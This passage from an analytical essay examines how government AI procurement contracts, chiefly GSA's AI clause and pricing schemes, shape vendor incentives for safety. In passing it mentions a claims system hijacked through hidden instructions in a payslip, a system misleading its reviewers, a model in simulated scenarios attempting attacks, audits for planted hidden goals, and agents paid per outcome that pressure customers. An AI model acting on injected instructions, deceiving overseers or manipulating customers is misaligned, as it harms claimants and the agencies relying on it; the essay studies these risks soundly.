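The March draft contains no bonus for a safe system, and none of these accounts of the later versions describes one. The vendor can only lose money, and how much is less clear than the 25% cap suggests. On the $10 million claims contract, the cap would be $2.5 million, but the clause charges only the reasonable cost of removing the system, and only after the agency has terminated the contract for cause. In the earlier example, a $2 million penalty with a 10% yearly chance of discovery was enough to make the vendor do its safety work. If removal costs $400,000, the expected penalty at the same chance of discovery is at most $40,000 a year, a fifth of what the vendor saves by skipping the work. The vendor might worry more about losing the rest of the contract.

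When an agency suspends an AI system, a vendor that charges by use loses income at once, but a vendor with a fixed annual price might keep collecting it unless the contract reduces the price during a suspension.

Zava points out that the seven-day notice runs from the day the vendor identifies a change, so it gives no advance warning. It also gives the vendor a reason not to test whether an update has weakened its safeguards, because a vendor that never tests has nothing to report. An agency would therefore do better to require specified tests of each new version.

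The March draft's 72-hour rule had a different gap. It used the legal definition of an information-security incident, which would probably cover a claimant who hijacked the system through a payslip, but probably not a system that misled its reviewers without anyone attacking it.

One term in the final clause could help the agency detect secret substitution. For AI agents, the vendor must provide a summary of recorded actions, including which model handled each step, so the agency could see whether the vendor had sent some claims to a cheaper model. But the duty covers only what the system performs and records, and the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

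### What industry objected to

The March draft's ban on refusals drew the sharpest objections. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concluded that the ban would override vendors' safety policies. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that the draft did not define "discretionary policies", and that safeguards are hard to separate from the rest of a model because developers build them in during training. GSA had tried to limit the demand by adding that vendors would not have to retrain a model, but that left unclear what vendors should do about refusals learned in training.

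In June, GSA dropped both the ban and a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centres on this kind of term.

The June version of the GSA AI clause drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that critics including Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles", which barred vendors from manipulating answers to favour an ideology. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, asked for a phased timeline and warned that GSA's plan to pass obligations down the supply chain would not work for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

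GSA made several changes in response. The final clause passes obligations down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control, but not models for which only the weights are published. It also drops most references to the principles and instead requires vendors to use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted that change with ‘Hallelujah’ (Will, 2026). She considered the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

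The concessions helped safety in one way and hurt it in another. Removing the ban on refusals protected safeguards that a buyer might have overridden. But the March draft had required vendors to supply tools for testing the working system, and the final text requires only best efforts to do so.

### Why paying by the token invites a cheaper model

Most developers charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word in English. The government also buys this way. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that in October 2026 GSA agreed to a 40% discount on token-based use of Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase.

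A seller paid by the token earns as much per token for a misleading summary as for an honest one. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, describe two ways to exploit per-token pricing. A seller can make the system write or reason at needless length, or secretly run a cheaper model. If a seller charges $10 per million tokens, replacing a model that costs $6 to run with one that costs $1 raises its margin from $4 to $9.

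Customers sometimes receive something other than the model they expect. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), they report that the outputs of 11 differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. A provider may compress a model to run it more cheaply and see no harm in doing so, so the differences do not prove that anyone cheated. But the compression could also have weakened a safeguard without anyone checking. The researchers could make the comparison only because Meta had published the models, so a buyer of a closed model, who has no reference copy, could not do the same.

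### Paying for convincing scores

Eden Saig, Ohad Einav and Inbal Talgam-Cohen proposed a remedy in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024). The buyer scores the output automatically and pays according to the score. The buyer cannot see which model the vendor ran, so it treats the score as evidence of which model was used, as in a statistical hypothesis test.

In a simple version, the buyer pays a bonus *B* if the score passes a threshold. The good model passes with probability *p* and the cheap one with probability *q*, and the cheap one saves the vendor *s*. The vendor uses the good model if

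*B* ≥ *s*/(*p* − *q*)

Suppose the agency checks 100 closed claims each month. The good model decides 95% of claims correctly and the cheap one 85%, but the cheap one saves the vendor $50,000 a month. The best threshold for paying a bonus is at least 91 correct decisions. The good model then passes 97% of the time and the cheap one about 6%, so a bonus of about $54,500 is enough to offset the savings. If the agency checks only 20 claims, the best threshold is 19. The good model then passes 74% of the time and the cheap one 18%, so the bonus has to rise to about $89,000.

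A real buyer rarely knows *s*. The three researchers therefore design contracts that work across a range of possible costs, and show that the best ones correspond to statistical tests against a set of hypotheses. In contracts they derived from standard benchmarks, the buyer was only slightly worse off for not knowing the vendor's costs.

Under this formula, no bonus is large enough to protect safety if two models decide ordinary claims equally well but one is easier to manipulate, because *p* then equals *q*. The agency could tell the models apart by including payslips that contain hidden instructions in the sample, as long as the models did not recognise them as tests.

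Later work has made the vendor's choices and the buyer's checks more realistic. The adaptive contracts described earlier let the buyer pay for a closer inspection. Sreenivas and Larson add a second hidden decision, because a vendor that runs the right model can still cut short the time it spends on each task. They assume that a model's accuracy after *x* tokens is

*M*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏˣ)

Here *M* is the model's highest attainable accuracy, and *k* sets how quickly accuracy approaches *M* as tokens are added. The buyer pays the vendor a share α of the value of the result. The vendor adds tokens until the next one would cost more than it earns, and it won't run the model unless α exceeds a minimum, τ = *c*/(*Mk*), where *c* is the cost of a token relative to the value of a point of accuracy. If only one model were available, the best share for the buyer to offer would be √τ.

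When a vendor can choose between two models, the buyer may prefer the worse one. Suppose the cheap model can reach 70% accuracy with a τ of 0.01, and the strong one can reach 90% with a τ of 0.04. If the vendor receives 10% of the value, it runs the cheap model at 63% accuracy, and the buyer keeps value equal to about 57 points of accuracy. The vendor switches to the strong model only when its share reaches about 45%. Accuracy then rises to 82%, but the buyer keeps only about 45 points. A buyer who cares only about accuracy should therefore offer 10% and accept the cheap model.

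Reasoning models can make the switch even more expensive because they spend many tokens before producing any correct answers. When both models need the same number of these initial tokens and improve at the same rate, the vendor demands a larger share before it will use the stronger one.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairs of open-weight models, using mathematics problems and exam questions from many subjects. They then simulated a buyer and a seller who learned by trial and error, and both ended up close to the strategies the theory predicts. This is encouraging evidence that simple contracts can work without much calculation, although neither side could game the score in the simulation.

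Quality in these experiments means accuracy. The 45% share would be worth paying if the buyer in the example valued the strong model's resistance to manipulation at more than about 11 points. But the buyer would be assuming that the more accurate model is also safer. In AISI's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks far more often than the older GPT-5.5, which is reason for caution about that assumption.

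### Paying for resolved conversations

Some vendors of AI customer-service agents charge for results. In 2025, Intercom charged $0.99 for each conversation that its Fin agent resolved. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. Sierra, a competitor, said it charged for outcomes such as resolved conversations, averted cancellations and extra sales, and usually charged nothing for an unresolved conversation.

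These terms give the vendor no reason to make answers longer than necessary, and the vendor earns less if it uses a cheaper model that fails more often. But customers who give up or believe a confident wrong answer also leave without asking for more help. An agent paid for preventing cancellations earns more by pressing people to stay.

The price also discourages caution. Handing a suspicious application to a human may be the safest thing a claims system can do, but the vendor would earn nothing for it. The agency could pay the same fee for a justified handover and take back the fee for any decision that a later review found wrong. It would then need reviewers who could identify both justified handovers and wrong decisions.

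### Model clauses and safety research

Other governments' standard terms follow a similar pattern. In 2025, an expert group supported by the European Commission updated its model clauses for buying AI. The clauses cover areas including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and audits, and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. They leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer could adopt every clause and still base payment only on speed.

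The UK government's Model Services Contract, which isn't specific to AI, links pay to performance by deducting "service credits" from the price when a supplier misses agreed targets. A British agency could set a target for how well an AI system resists manipulation, but it would first need a measure it trusted. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local agencies that San José helped to found, publishes a vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to describe their systems. The shared fact sheet saves small buyers work and makes vendors easier to compare, but it depends on what vendors choose to disclose.

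Funders of safety research can pay for results through prizes. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI system reveal what it knows. It judged proposals largely by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would fail. It received 197 proposals, but nobody had solved the problem, so it paid out $274,000 for promising ideas instead.

A prize is easier to judge when the organiser plants the faults. DARPA, the US defence research agency, hid 70 flaws in real software for the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The competing systems found 54 and repaired 43, and the winning team received $4 million. A funder of AI safety could similarly train a model to pursue a hidden goal and pay whoever discovers it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tried this without a prize in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four teams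 found the goal, and the fourth lacked access to the model's weights and training data. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so finding them is necessary but not enough to show that a method works.

In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer goes further and promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009, governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, provided the vaccines met a published specification. A government could promise to buy a tool that detects, say, 90% of planted faults in models the tool's developers have never seen. Without such a specification, developers would have to trust officials to recognise a good tool, and officials might be tempted to reject it once the developers had paid to build it.

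### Can purchasing power make AI safer?

Supporters of using public purchasing to improve safety can point to GSA's order in the mid-1980s of about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver-side airbags, when hardly any new American cars had them. The order gave Ford a large first customer, although federal safety rules were about to push carmakers in the same direction. However, it is easy to check whether a car has an airbag, while many safety properties of AI systems are hard to measure. GSA's AI clause could also spread beyond government, since Zava recommends that private buyers borrow its structure.

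Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, calls the idea of regulating AI through purchasing a "regulatory hallucination" in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that public buyers lack the skills and have few settled standards to rely on, so the industry they are supposed to regulate may end up setting the terms. Tillipman similarly argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that an agreement between one agency and one company can't supply the public debate and durability that rules on military AI need.

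The most serious of these objections is that agencies have too little expertise. GSA's clause gives them the right to run their own tests, but someone has to write those tests. Zava warns that for a buyer without its own tests, an evaluation window "is just a countdown". A central office could write and update tests for many agencies, which would help small ones most. It would still struggle to measure honesty, or how a system behaves when nobody is watching, because even the best specialists can't yet do so reliably.

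Even the federal government had to soften its terms, and a town buying a claims system would have much less influence. Buying through a reseller weakens the buyer further. If an outside developer retires a model, the final clause requires the reseller only to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. But giving buyers more bargaining power would not always have made AI safer. In March, GSA wanted systems that could not refuse work because of a vendor's own policies, and vendors' resistance helped get that demand removed.

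GSA's process was more accountable than a private contract negotiation would be. It took two rounds of public comments and held a listening session, but it put the clause into force as a deviation from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) had mentioned both routes in June.

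The final clause also gives officials wide discretion to test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant, and worried that officials could use it to exclude vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still left some room for political misuse, though less than earlier drafts did.

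This discretion affects safety as well as free speech. If officials are allowed to suspend a system for political reasons, safety work does less to protect the vendor's income, so the threat of suspension gives the vendor less reason to do that work. Secret tests make this worse because outsiders can't see what the government is penalizing. An agency could keep its current test cases secret but publish its scoring rules, and release the old cases once it had replaced them.
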